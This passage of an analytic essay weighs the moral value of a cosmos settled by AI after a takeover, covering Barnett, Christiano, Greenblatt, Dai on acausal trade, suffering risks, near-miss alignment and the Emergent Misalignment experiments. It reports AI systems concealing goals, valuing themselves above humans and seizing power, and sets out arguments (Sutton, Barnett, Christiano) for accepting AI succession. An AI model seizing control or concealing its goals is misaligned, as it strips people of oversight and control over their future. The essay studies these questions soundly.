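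Shiller's conclusion doesn't apply to most takeovers because he assumes that people deliberately design their successors. Successors that people chose belong to the human-settled cosmos, so his argument raises A and gives no reason to change M. Greenblatt raised a related possibility with Barnett. If both selfish humans and accidental AIs would leave most of the universe's potential unused, the best plan would be to carefully build a successor with moral views that people could broadly accept without knowing their own place in the future.

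Richard Sutton, whom Yudkowsky and Soares criticise, relies more on a prediction. He argues that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and build systems that surpass people, and that the most intelligent agents will in time acquire the most resources and power. He therefore urges people to prepare for the succession rather than resist it. Even if the prediction is right, the successors could be miserable or unconscious, so Sutton needs a separate argument that they would be worth having. If he is right that succession is inevitable, humanity cannot choose permanent renunciation, and R drops out of the comparison.

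### What AI systems prefer

Barnett accepts that claims about AI values need evidence about the goals AI systems develop. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, looks for such evidence by testing whether a utility function can describe language models' choices across many scenarios. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Random choices would not fit one, because a model choosing at random might pick the first outcome over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

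The models' choices were surprisingly coherent, and larger models were more coherent than smaller ones. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, this challenges the view that AI outputs merely reflect biases in the training data. The newsletter is not an independent assessment, because the Center for AI Safety produced both it and the paper. Coherent preferences could still have come from the training data, since human writing contains many stable opinions.

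Coherence makes it somewhat more plausible that AI systems have preferences that a preference utilitarian should count, but those preferences need not be good. The AI that wants tiny titanium cubes, for example, is perfectly coherent. Mazeika and colleagues also report troubling preferences in models, including valuing themselves above humans and hostility to particular people, despite their developers' efforts to control them.

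Barnett's supporters and critics could both use that finding. An AI that values AI systems highly might create many of them and treat them well, as the parity argument requires. But valuing the existence of AIs is different from valuing their happiness, and hostility towards individuals is a bad sign in any agent that might control a galaxy. When the researchers trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, and the change carried over to new scenarios. The preferences of such models therefore depend heavily on their training.

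Gurnee and colleagues detected an objection inside Claude that the model did not state. This is some evidence that a model's preferences are not limited to what it says, but it does not show what the model would do with real power.

None of this is strong evidence about systems able to take over. Choosing between described outcomes has no consequences for the model, and a model that is forced to choose can appear to have a preference when it is indifferent. Stronger systems will go through further training, which may change their goals, and an AI that could foresee the consequences of its answers might conceal its goals. The systems that seize power will also be unrepresentative, because those most satisfied with human control have the least reason to try. The current findings are modest evidence against the view that AI values are a random draw from all possible goals, but they don't settle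 whether a powerful AI would devote galaxies to anyone's welfare.

### What parity does to the break-even probability

At exact parity m is 1, so the formula's denominator, 1 − m, is zero. This is because the probability of takeover has no effect on the value of building if a human-settled and an AI-settled cosmos are equally good. Building is worth A whether or not AI takes over, and it is better than renunciation as long as A is greater than R.

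This conclusion holds if m is at least as large as r, which is a much weaker condition than parity. The table compares Barnett's view with the values of m derived above from Greenblatt's guesses and Shah's toy model.

| View | m | p* if r = 0.01 | p* if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's parity | about 1 | none: building is always better | none: building is always better |
| Greenblatt's guesses | 0.2 to 0.25 | none: building is always better | 0.63 to 0.67 |
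| Shah's toy model | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Even slight confidence that AI successors count as much as human ones can matter. Someone who gives this a 5 per cent chance, and otherwise expects an AI-settled cosmos to be worth nothing, should set m at 0.05. If r is 0.01, that rules out permanent renunciation. But the result is fragile, because a further one-in-2,000 chance that the AI-settled cosmos is worth −100 would bring the average back to zero.

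These figures describe the long-run total and leave out the special claims of people alive today, who may have strong reasons to resist a takeover however happy their successors would be. A commenter accused Barnett of sometimes sounding as if human extinction might be fine if it led to greater welfare, and saw that implication as a reason to reject classical utilitarianism. Barnett answered that the deaths of eight billion people would be a devastating tragedy, "still incredibly awful, but not on a cosmic scale".

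## Partial value from shared goals and from trade

A misaligned AI could do some good with the galaxies even if most of its goals were alien. Some of what it wanted might be valuable, or it might make things that other civilisations value in exchange for something it wants. Greenblatt and Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, think that for these reasons a cosmos settled by AI could keep some of the value of one settled by humans, though they guess that it would fall well short of the equal value Barnett suggests.

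### Children and corporations

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano gives two reasons why it could be good for AI systems to spread through the universe and achieve their goals. They might be aligned, and so share our goals, or they might flourish on their own terms in a way we would be glad about. Forced to guess, he says the second possibility recovers 25 per cent of the expected value that people lose by building unaligned AI, though more thought could move this figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

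If the loss would otherwise be total, his guess makes m equal to 0.25. At r = 0.01, no probability of takeover then justifies renunciation, and at r = 0.5 the break-even probability is two thirds. The case for preventing a takeover weakens much less. In an interview about the essay with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2018), Christiano said that if an unaligned AI did half as well as humans, avoiding that outcome would still be half as important as avoiding extinction.

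Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks these people are comparing AI to the children we raise, and that it would be just as accurate to compare it to the corporations we create. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or some remnant of profit that no longer served any purpose. He doesn't think either comparison is close to accurate, but he uses the corporate one to show that we can't take a pleasant outcome for granted.

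Barnett quotes this essay in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, where he suggests that low estimates of the value of AI futures often come from a stereotyped image of the paperclip maximiser. His evidence includes a Twitter poll he ran, which can show what image people have in mind but not whether it is wrong.

Christiano also distinguishes whether an AI is a moral patient from whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants, two questions that sympathy for AI tends to merge. A cruel dictator is a moral patient because he can suffer, but that is no reason to give him a galaxy. He worries that developers will soon be able to make AI systems that are very good at winning sympathy. If a PepsiCo-like AI seemed more human than humans do, anyone who objected to handing it the universe might look like a moral monster. He accepts that people are also quite capable of the opposite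 mistake, mistreating beings that deserve their compassion.

### Giving the universe to strangers

Christiano's reason for caring about some unaligned AI starts from the golden rule. He wants to help people who can offer him nothing, largely because he would want their help if the positions were reversed, and he feels much the same about aliens. If alignment is hard, humans may be in a similar position with an unaligned AI. Humans have all the power because they arrived first, but using it to keep the universe for themselves could carry a serious risk of extinction. He suggests that a "good cosmic citizen" might hand control to an alien mind instead of taking that risk.

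Christiano gave 80,000 Hours a more precise version of the argument. Suppose a computer could run evolution again on a planet like the early Earth and produce a new intelligent species. Someone who did not yet know which species' preferences they would end up with would have no reason to favour ours, because both came from the same kind of process. But people know they have human preferences, and the other species' future might be much worse by those preferences. Christiano thinks that how far to set that knowledge aside is a very hard moral question. He also relies less on the argument when the AI comes from a process that only loosely resembles evolution, as today's AI does.

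The essay then describes an AI that one might willingly hand the universe to. A civilisation would simulate evolution until the simulated planet had a civilisation slightly less advanced than its own, then show the inhabitants the real world and give them control. If every civilisation did this, each would leave its home and receive a new one inside somebody else's simulation. Christiano thinks this would be much better for everyone than accepting a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

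A selfish civilisation could spoil the arrangement by keeping its own universe and accepting another. The simulators would therefore test civilisations and release only those that would hand over control if the roles were reversed. This also gives a self-interested civilisation a reason to be generous, because it might be in such a simulation and would need to choose generously to be released.

One of Christiano's readers pointed out that the simulators also need to know how carefully a civilisation would select its own successors, because one that would give control to anyone is no better a choice than a random civilisation. They can't find out by simulating everything it would do, because its own simulations might need more computing power than they have. Christiano proposed releasing a civilisation with a probability equal to the chance that it would run the same scheme. The reader replied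 that predicting an alien society's behaviour that accurately might be about as hard as alignment.

Christiano calls the plan "hideously intractable" and "completely insane". He uses it to argue that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, which many of his colleagues denied. He counts an AI as a good successor only if he would prefer giving it control to a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction counts as zero, the successor's future must be worth at least nine tenths of the future with aligned AI. A cosmos settled by AI could be worth much less than that and still be better than the restrained future.

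Christiano would prefer aligned AI even if he knew how to build an AI that would probably be a good successor, because aligned AI keeps people's options open. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* what arrangement he would accept in a hundred years, he said humanity would probably need longer than that to be ready to replace itself. He thinks people shouldn't build a technology yet if they can cope with it only by handing it control of the world.

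### Whether a good successor is simply aligned

Several readers objected that Christiano had described aligned AI under another name. Anyone who would give the universe to a simulated civilisation presumably hopes it will want roughly the right things. How good the result is doesn't depend on whether the civilisation's values came from careful programming or from a second run of evolution.

Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly, to mean that an AI is trying to do what a particular person wants. An AI that buys apples because it believes the person likes them is aligned even if the person prefers oranges. A simulated species would pursue its own ends rather than try to do what we want, so it would be unaligned in his sense however admirable those ends were.

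The objection does affect which term of the break-even formula the value belongs in. A successor that people deliberately chose counts towards A, like Shiller's artificial replacements. It would raise M only if an AI that took control against human wishes happened to resemble it.

The same applies to *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a blogger's case for eventually letting AI make most high-stakes decisions. Its conditions for a handover include strong evidence that the AI is not secretly scheming and that the AI is willing to revise its values in response to arguments. An AI that seized power by deception would fail the first condition. Bentham's Bulldog also worries that profit-maximising AIs without clear moral aims could gain most of the world's resources, which is close to Christiano's automated PepsiCo.

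### Greenblatt's third and ninth

Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, asked others in the field whether by their values a universe run by misaligned AI "rounds to zero". Greenblatt answered that it would have substantial value. He guessed that, compared with a future in which he personally controlled everything, human control "only loses like 1/3 of the value". For AI control he said it was "more like 1/9 of the value". He said he was incredibly unconfident in these numbers, which leave out any trade with distant civilisations.

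His wording is ambiguous. If he meant that human control keeps a third of the value and AI control keeps a ninth, m is 1/9 divided by 1/3, or 1/3. If he meant that human control loses a third and so keeps two thirds, m is 1/9 divided by 2/3, or 1/6. At r = 0.5, the break-even probability is 0.75 on the first reading and 0.6 on the second. At r = 0.01, renouncing is never the better choice on either reading.

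Both values are close to the 0.2 to 0.25 implied by the guesses he gave Barnett. That is some sign that his view is stable, but it doesn't add independent evidence, since he made both sets of guesses.

### Unused galaxies and galaxies others might use

Greenblatt thinks control by AI would be considerably better than no one ever using the universe's distant resources on a large scale. But he thinks it would probably be somewhat worse than no spacefaring civilisation coming from Earth, because aliens might settle the galaxies that the AI would otherwise have taken.

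The first baseline is an empty cosmos, which has value zero here. The second is a cosmos without settlers from Earth, which could be worth more because aliens might settle it. Suppose that aliens would eventually reach half the galaxies and use them 40 per cent as well as humans would. The second baseline would then be worth 0.2, and an AI-settled cosmos worth 1/6, or about 0.17, would be better than an empty one but worse than leaving the galaxies to the aliens.

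A commenter on Christiano's essay went further and argued that if valuable alien life could arise in our part of the universe, an expansionist AI with no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone. How much worse depends on how many galaxies aliens would reach. If the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light years away, as Soares guesses, they might arrive too late to use many of the galaxies near us.

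The second baseline also changes the case for renunciation, because humans who gave up advanced AI and stayed on Earth would also leave the galaxies to the aliens. In the example, r would then be a little over 0.2 rather than 0.01, and with m at 1/6 the break-even probability would be about 0.96. So Greenblatt's ranking does not fit well with an r of 0.01. If an AI-settled cosmos is worse than having no civilisation from Earth at all, it is also worse than a restrained future that leaves the galaxies alone and is good for the people on Earth. A high enough probability of takeover would then justify renouncing advanced AI, although it might have to be very close to 1.

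### How acausal trade could add value

Greenblatt attributes perhaps half the value of AI being in control to the AI's own goals and half to acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can each predict what the other would do in return.

Suppose an AI wants titanium cubes and controls 100 galaxies. A civilisation that wants happy lives controls 100 others, so far away that no signal can ever pass between them. Conditions differ, so each of the AI's galaxies could produce one unit of cubes or two units of happy life, while each of the civilisation's could produce two units of cubes or one of happy life. If each ignores the other, the totals are 100 units of cubes and 100 of happy life. If each gives ten galaxies to what the other wants, both totals rise to 110.

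The AI and the civilisation can't sign a contract or check that the other delivers. But each may know enough about the kinds of minds that exist to work out how the other reasons, perhaps by simulating it. Each then gives up ten galaxies only if it predicts that the other will do so on the same condition. If the AI were disposed to keep all its galaxies, the civilisation would predict this and build no cubes.

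Such trade depends on a disputed view of rational choice. An agent that considers only what its actions cause would keep everything, since nothing it does can affect a place its signals never reach. The AI would also have to predict the decisions of minds it has never met, and do so accurately enough for them to rely on it.

The trade puts 20 units of happy life in the AI's galaxies, and M includes all of them because it measures the value of the reachable universe. But the distant civilisation gave up 10 units of its own in exchange, so someone who cares equally about happy lives everywhere should count a net gain of 10.

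Trade could also benefit a human-settled cosmos, so adding its gains only to M would overstate m. In his exchange with Dai, Greenblatt guessed that gains from trade might be worth 10 per cent of the value of our universe, about as much as the ninth he gave to AI control without trade. If trade adds a ninth of that value to each future, m becomes 1/2 on the first reading of his numbers and 2/7 on the second. At r = 0.5, the break-even probability rises to 1 and 0.7 respectively.

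### Dai's objections to counting on trade

Wei Dai, who has written extensively on decision theory, asked Greenblatt why he assumed that either source of value was positive. Dai's best guess is that control by misaligned AI has negative expected value, partly because he gives some weight to suffering-focused ethics and thinks the worst uses of resources may outweigh the best.

Agents who can predict each other can make threats as well as offers. Dai is particularly concerned about commitment races, in which each agent hurries to bind itself to a demand first, so that the other has to give way. If both bind themselves to incompatible demands, they may carry out threats that neither wanted to.

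Greenblatt expects threats to destroy less value than trade creates, because carrying out a threat wastes resources. He also thinks there is a simple way to avoid rash commitments. An agent can resolve to act as if it had always followed the right procedure for making commitments, once it understands what that procedure would have been. He expects this to work in practice but concedes that it might not. Dai is less optimistic.

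Dai also fears that a misaligned AI would compete with better civilisations. Some AIs elsewhere might be vulnerable to manipulation by agents who can predict them, and a misaligned AI could gain influence over them that an aligned civilisation would have used well. Greenblatt called this a reasonable concern but thought it unlikely that extortion affects more than 5 per cent of usable resources. His figure for the gains from trade was 10 per cent. He was wildly uncertain about both figures, and they differ only by a factor of two, so they are weak evidence that trade matters more.

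Dai thinks our universe may be a very small part of everything that exists, so most of the good or harm a civilisation does could come from its acausal influence on other universes. In his view, an aligned civilisation would probably make those universes better, while a misaligned AI would probably make them worse. That harm might be much greater than any good the AI did here through trade.

Greenblatt replied that a small universe should have little influence as well as little direct value. Others will make concessions to whoever controls our galaxies only to the extent that they care what happens there. Influence would matter more than direct value only if distant civilisations cared more about our universe, relative to their other concerns, than its rulers did. He thinks it reasonably likely that preferences do differ in this way, making acausal trade the main source of value or disvalue.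 The disagreement about whether a misaligned AI's influence would be good or bad therefore remains important even if he is right that a small universe has little influence.

Including effects elsewhere in the break-even calculation means adding them to the value of each future. Suppose AI control is worth 1/6 here but does 0.3 of harm elsewhere, while human control is worth 1 here and does 0.3 of good elsewhere. M is then about −0.13 and A is 1.3. If a restrained humanity is worth 0.01 and has no influence elsewhere, the break-even probability of takeover is about 0.90. Without these effects, no probability of takeover would justify renouncing advanced AI. Both 0.3 values are invented, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the real ones.

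### What seizing power reveals about an AI's goals

Greenblatt compares human control with control by AIs that succeeded in acquiring most power. He says that their success changes what their values are likely to be. If an AI has taken over, its developers evidently failed to give it values that would have stopped it from seizing control, and they may have failed to give it other values too.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 80 per cent of the advanced AIs developers might build would have fairly human values and, if in control, would make a future worth 0.5. The other 20 per cent would have alien values and make a future worth 0.02. The average across all these AIs is about 0.40. Now suppose that the AIs with human values would seize power 5 per cent of the time and the alien ones 50 per cent of the time. Only two in seven takeovers would then be by AIs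 with human values, so the average value after a takeover would be about 0.16. Using this average instead of 0.40 lowers the break-even probability at r = 0.5 from 0.84 to 0.59.

Estimates for unaligned AI in general, such as Christiano's 25 per cent, are therefore probably too high for an AI that has seized power. Greenblatt's estimate of one ninth should need less adjustment, because he was considering takeovers when he gave it. People who seize power are selected in a similar way, so the size of the discount depends on which humans would otherwise be in control.

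A gradual takeover might select AI systems differently. If people slowly let AI systems run companies and governments, no system has to betray anyone, so a loss of control is weaker evidence about whether the systems are deceptive. But Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competition would by default push developers towards AI that is very effective at acquiring influence, whether or not it robustly shares human values. The systems that ended up with the most resources would then be those best at getting them, as in his example of the automated PepsiCo.

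## The argument that an AI-settled cosmos could be far worse than nothing

An AI that took over might make things that are bad in themselves, as well as things that are worthless or good. Dai's best guess is that control by misaligned AI has negative expected value. That can be right only if the AI could produce enough suffering to outweigh whatever good it does. Writers who give priority to preventing suffering have described several ways this could happen, all of which require that at least some of the AI's machines can have experiences.

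### Astronomical suffering and negative value

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. A settled cosmos could reach that scale even if only a tiny fraction of its inhabitants suffered. Bostrom's lower estimate is that the local supercluster could hold 10²³ biological people at a time. If one in a million of them lived in torment, there would be 10¹⁷ victims, more than ten million times the present human population, even if everyone else were happy.

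Sotala and Gloor distinguish between three outcomes. In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that the total suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they do so among everyone who ever lives. If each happy life counts as +1 and each unhappy one as −1, only the last outcome makes the whole future worse than an empty cosmos, so an s-risk can come true in a universe that is still good on balance.

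The break-even probability depends on how the suffering compares with the value of a human-settled cosmos. Suppose an AI-settled cosmos contains nothing good. Let s be the share of its resources that produces suffering, and i the intensity of that suffering, meaning how bad a unit of resources spent on it is relative to how good the same unit would be in human hands. Then m = −s × i. If the AI spends 1 per cent of its resources on suffering with i = 1, m is −0.01. At r = 0.01, p* is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. That cosmos would contain an immense amount of suffering, yet p* is only about one percentage point lower than for an empty one.

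The researcher Tobias Baumann sorts s-risks by their cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of an agent pursuing its goals, agential ones are harms an agent causes on purpose, and natural ones, such as the suffering of wild animals, occur without any agent's involvement. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, examples of incidental s-risks include exploiting minds for an interstellar civilisation's computations, running detailed simulations of evolution, and spreading wildlife through the universe. If an AI that doesn't care about minds causes suffering, it will probably be incidental. Suffering caused on purpose seems less likely but could be far more intense.

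### Worker minds

A superintelligence pursuing almost any large goal might build worker robots, factories, supercomputers and machinery for settling space. Evolution produced many sentient animals, and Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, takes this as weak evidence that some of the easiest ways to build a capable mind also give it the capacity to suffer, though he accepts that perhaps none of these machines would. An AI with no preference against suffering would build minds that suffer for even the slightest gain in efficiency. Writers on s-risks call such minds suffering subroutines.

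Sotala and Gloor explain why these minds might have bad experiences without good ones to balance them. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions push an animal towards a specific response, as fear makes it flee, while positive emotions have less specific effects. Joy, for example, leads to play, which builds skills and friendships that may be useful later. An AI that ran its workers as a command economy would want them to respond quickly to trouble, but might not want them to build up resources of their own. It could therefore give them something like fear and leave out joy.

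That is a hypothesis about animals that evolved, and an engineer has more options than evolution had. Sotala and Gloor mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would respond to damage by feeling less happy without ever suffering. An indifferent AI would have no reason to prefer either this design or one based on pain, and it might use a third that felt nothing.

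In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Tomasik suggests that a robot worker's distress could differ from an animal's. The robot might switch off its fear when its own destruction served the AI, yet find any failure to achieve the AI's goals extremely distressing. Tomasik also argues that few such workers may be needed in the long run. Setting up paperclip factories on many planets takes adaptable intelligence, but once the factories are running, simple machines could repeat the same steps with few accidents, no conflict and no hunger, and a few supervisors would be enough. The exception is an AI whose goal requires endless complicated computation.

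### Simulations run for knowledge

Some questions are hard to answer without a simulation. An AI might simulate people in detail to study their psychology and then delete them. It might rerun the evolution of life many times to estimate how common aliens are and what they are likely to want. If the simulated creatures were conscious, each run would repeat the hunger, disease and predation of Earth's history. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer "mind crime".

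Tomasik thinks the AI might need to run very detailed simulations. He cites the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step. But simulating a planet exactly would seem to take more matter than the planet contains, so an AI with billions of planets could simulate at most billions of worlds that way. It would have to model most things roughly and simulate in detail only what mattered to its question. Ecologists already learn useful things from very rough models that contain no one who could suffer.

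The amount of research also matters. The cheesecake-loving superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe devotes one galaxy in a billion to research. Even if all that research consisted of suffering five times as bad as the best human use of resources is good, m would be only five billionths below zero.

### Why an easily satisfied AI might cause more suffering

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to keep research short, because every computer it builds uses material that could have become paperclips. An AI that only wants to protect a single paperclip has no such reason, and Gloor, who credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the idea, points out that it would have almost nothing else to do with its galaxies. It could use them to watch for threats, simulate possible alien attackers and repeatedly check its beliefs about physics. By-products might then take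 up most of its resources.

The same could be true of an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. Gloor thinks reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for doing well, is more likely to produce one. Such an AI might still spread through space to protect its reward.

This complicates the hope that an AI with modest goals would leave most of the universe alone. It might if its plans were also modest, and Tomasik thinks an AI designed to favour simple plans could kill everyone without settling space. But an AI that wanted to be as certain as possible of a small success could use everything within reach. Gloor raises the reassuring possibility that an AI with few wants would be easy to bargain with. Others could offer it a little extra security in return for the use of its galaxies.

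If an AI of this kind spent half its resources on simulations, m could be anywhere from zero to well below −0.5. At an intensity of one hundredth, m is −0.005 and p* at r = 0.01 is still about 0.985. At equal intensity, m is −0.5 and p* is 0.66. The lower intensity seems more plausible, because most simulated creatures would presumably not be suffering as much as possible all the time, and much of the computing power would go to things other than their experiences.

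### Conflict and carried-out threats

An AI that is indifferent to suffering may still cause it to put pressure on others who care about it. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that creates large numbers of suffering minds to force such an agent to give way in a conflict. The agent might be another AI, an alien civilisation or, as in the threats Dai fears, someone too far away for any signal to reach.

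The danger of suffering comes from threats that fail, because the AI never has to carry out a threat that works. A threat could fail if both sides had bound themselves in advance not to back down.

An AI that carried out threats could do great harm with few resources, because it would choose whatever its target hated most. If the worst use of resources is five times as bad as the best use is good, using 0.2 per cent of the cosmos to carry out threats lowers m by as much as using 1 per cent for suffering one-fifth as bad.

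Gloor also considers war between expanding civilisations. If life is common enough, misaligned AIs could eventually run into one another or into civilisations full of happy beings. They might compromise, or they might fight where their territories met. Each side in such a war would have an incentive to threaten deliberate cruelty, though the war would not have to involve any.

### Near misses

On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that an AI with goals close to human ones could make a worse universe than an AI with very different goals. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to create beings like us except as tools, while one that almost shares human values might create enormous numbers of them and get something important wrong about their lives. He calls an attempt at alignment that falls just short a "near miss".

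His most extreme example is an AI with a perfect formula, V, for how good a future is by human standards. Its builders tell it to maximise V, but a cosmic ray flips the sign in its memory, so it maximises −V. It then uses its complete understanding of human values to create the future that humans would most want to avoid. A more accurate formula makes the result worse. If people have taught the AI to care about insects, it also fills the universe with tormented insects.

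Tomasik hopes this example is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays, and separate teams could check one another's work for misplaced minus signs. But people do make errors of this kind. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake security warning by email. Charles Delavan, a campaign aide, told a colleague that the email was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The mistake helped hackers get into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

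In his other example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the abnormal brains it builds suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik's 2014 essay suggests this could happen if an AI simulating human lives left out details to save computing power, because the simplified people might go mad. The suffering would be much less intense than after a sign flip, because the AI wouldn't be trying to cause it. But the AI would be trying to make as many of these minds as possible, so they could take up close to 100 per cent of resources.

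The risk of a near miss therefore rises and then falls as alignment research advances. It is close to zero with no research, because AI goals are then nowhere near human values, and zero with perfect research, because the AI does what people want. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of either 0 or 100 per cent. More research could increase or reduce the danger, depending on which side of the peak we are on. In the 2014 essay, he says the danger is greatest when researchers can give an AI roughly human goals but cannot keep control of it. If they keep control, they can see that the creatures are miserable and fix the problem.

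Tomasik also calculates when telling an AI to prevent suffering could backfire. Suppose that the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is possible. An AI that minimised suffering could remove at most that millionth, but if its goal were reversed, it would multiply the suffering about a million times. On these assumptions, the instruction does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million. He calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether the problem is real. Reversing the goal of maximising happiness alone would do less harm, because happiness is also rare compared with what is possible, and the AI could remove only the little that would have existed.

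### Doubts about the near-miss argument

Tomasik does not claim that near misses are worse overall than AI with alien goals. An AI that filled the universe with depressed people might share enough human values to avoid causing the worst agonies, such as torture. A paperclip maximiser would have no such values to keep it from torturing the creatures in its simulations. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience so badly that it created much less of it, and so less suffering, than an aligned AI would. But he thinks a sign flip, or a more realistic failure like it, might be so terrible that even a tiny chance of it makes near misses the most dangerous case.

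Whether the argument counts against alignment research depends on how much one cares about happiness. Suppose that research would cut the chance of a takeover from 40 per cent to 20 per cent, that a human-settled cosmos is worth 1, and that takeovers without the research are worth zero. The expected value of building AI without the research is then 0.6. Suppose also that, with the research, a share f of takeovers leads to the worst possible outcome, a cosmos filled with suffering and worth −5, while the rest are still worth zero. The expected value is then 0.8 − f, so the research is worthwhile unless more than a fifth of the remaining takeovers lead to that outcome. Someone who cared only about suffering, and expected none in a human-settled cosmos, would oppose the research if f were above zero at all.

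Such near misses belong in M only when the AI escapes human control. If people remain in charge and can correct the mistake, the suffering is temporary and lowers the value of the human-settled cosmos.

### Emergent misalignment

Recent experiments on language models provide some evidence about whether values can turn bad all at once. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user code with security flaws and doesn't disclose them. The examples contained no discussion of ethics. When the researchers asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes recommended violence or claimed that AI should enslave humans. On one set of selected questions, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

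The change did not appear when the user in the examples had a legitimate reason to ask for insecure code, such as teaching a class on computer security. So the model seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant that would secretly harm its users, not just a bad way of writing code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified a pattern of internal activity in such models that they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made a model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

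These results make inverted values somewhat more plausible than if a cosmic ray were the only way they could arise. They suggest that a model acquires its good or bad traits partly together. If so, training is less likely to preserve every human value except one, as in Yudkowsky's example of a mind that lacks boredom, but a small fault in training could turn many traits bad at once.

A villain is still very different from a reversed formula for human values. A character who wants to dominate people or take revenge on them need not want as much suffering as possible, and would have no obvious reason to fill distant galaxies with victims. The models were also inconsistent. Most of their answers remained harmless, so they hardly resembled an agent pursuing one goal for billions of years. Developers can look for changes this blatant and reverse them. A subtler change in a more capable system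 would be more worrying, particularly if the system ruled over many subordinate minds and enjoyed being cruel to them. Nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of that from these experiments.

### Comparing suffering under human and AI control

In the 2014 essay, Tomasik roughly compares the suffering to expect from an uncontrolled AI with that from an AI inspired by human values. His scores, which he calls made up, are in arbitrary units. Negative numbers stand for suffering and positive ones for suffering prevented. The table adds the totals.

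| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker minds and other subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Behaviour people would find crazy or extreme | −10 | |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Wild nature, real or simulated | | −3.2 |
| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
| Unknown physics that allows a larger universe | −100 | −70 |
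| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

People have more empathy than a typical AI would, so Tomasik expects them to run kinder experiments. But they are also more interested in creating minds like their own, and some of these minds might suffer in violent games or as unnoticed background characters. The totals are almost equal. Tomasik says elsewhere that a first guess may favour human-inspired AI, but the scores do not support this. He also says the analysis has huge error bars. Leaving out the speculative row on unknown physics, which nobody knows how to estimate, changes the totals to −110 and about −158, so even the small gap between them depends on that row.

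In the forum discussion *Seeking Estimates for P(Hell)*, a negative utilitarian, someone who aims only or mainly to reduce suffering, gives probabilities from a similar point of view. The participant estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was good by negative utilitarian standards, and about 30 per cent that it was bad. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, which was working on AI alignment at the time. The estimate concerns one organisation's influence, but it gives some indication of how uncertain people with these values are about the benefits of controlling AI.

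The same participant put the chance that uncontrolled AI would create "hells" at more than one in 10,000, and supposed that these would use 10⁻¹⁵ of the AI's computing power. If that power could otherwise support 10³⁰ people for 10¹⁰ years, the hells would contain 10²⁵ years of torment. At a probability of one in 10,000, the expected amount is 10²¹ years, which is why the participant thought preventing it was an excellent use of money. But for someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, this torment would lower m by only about 10⁻¹⁹ if it were as intense as the happiness, and p* would not noticeably change.

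Tomasik's scores can't supply a value for m, because they leave out happiness. If only suffering counts, A and M are both negative, and the restrained future may well be better than either. Tomasik expects space settlement to increase suffering significantly whoever carries it out.

### AI that faithfully follows flawed values

AI aligned with present-day values could also produce suffering on a large scale. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, July 2026) argues that people who work on governing AI have largely overlooked this. It distinguishes human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with misaligned goals, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. An AI of the last kind might expand factory farming, spread wild animals to new planets, or copy lives that contain severe and chronic suffering. It might also fix today's norms in place so that later generations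 could not improve on them.

They want governments and developers to assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep AI under responsible human control and cooperate internationally based on compassionate values. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* makes a similar appeal. Both show that large-scale suffering could have many causes other than a malfunctioning machine, but a list of possible causes is not evidence of how much of the cosmos any of them would affect.

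Flawed values can lower A as well as M. Suppose an AI spreads factory farming because its builders never thought about it. If they would have objected on reflection, the AI is misaligned and the harm lowers M. If they would have approved, the harm lowers A. Gloor's examples of controlled AI gone wrong also lower A. Religious fundamentalists might instruct an AI to punish sinners, or an AI's builders might give every living person, including those who enjoy hurting others, a planet or a galaxy to rule without restrictions.

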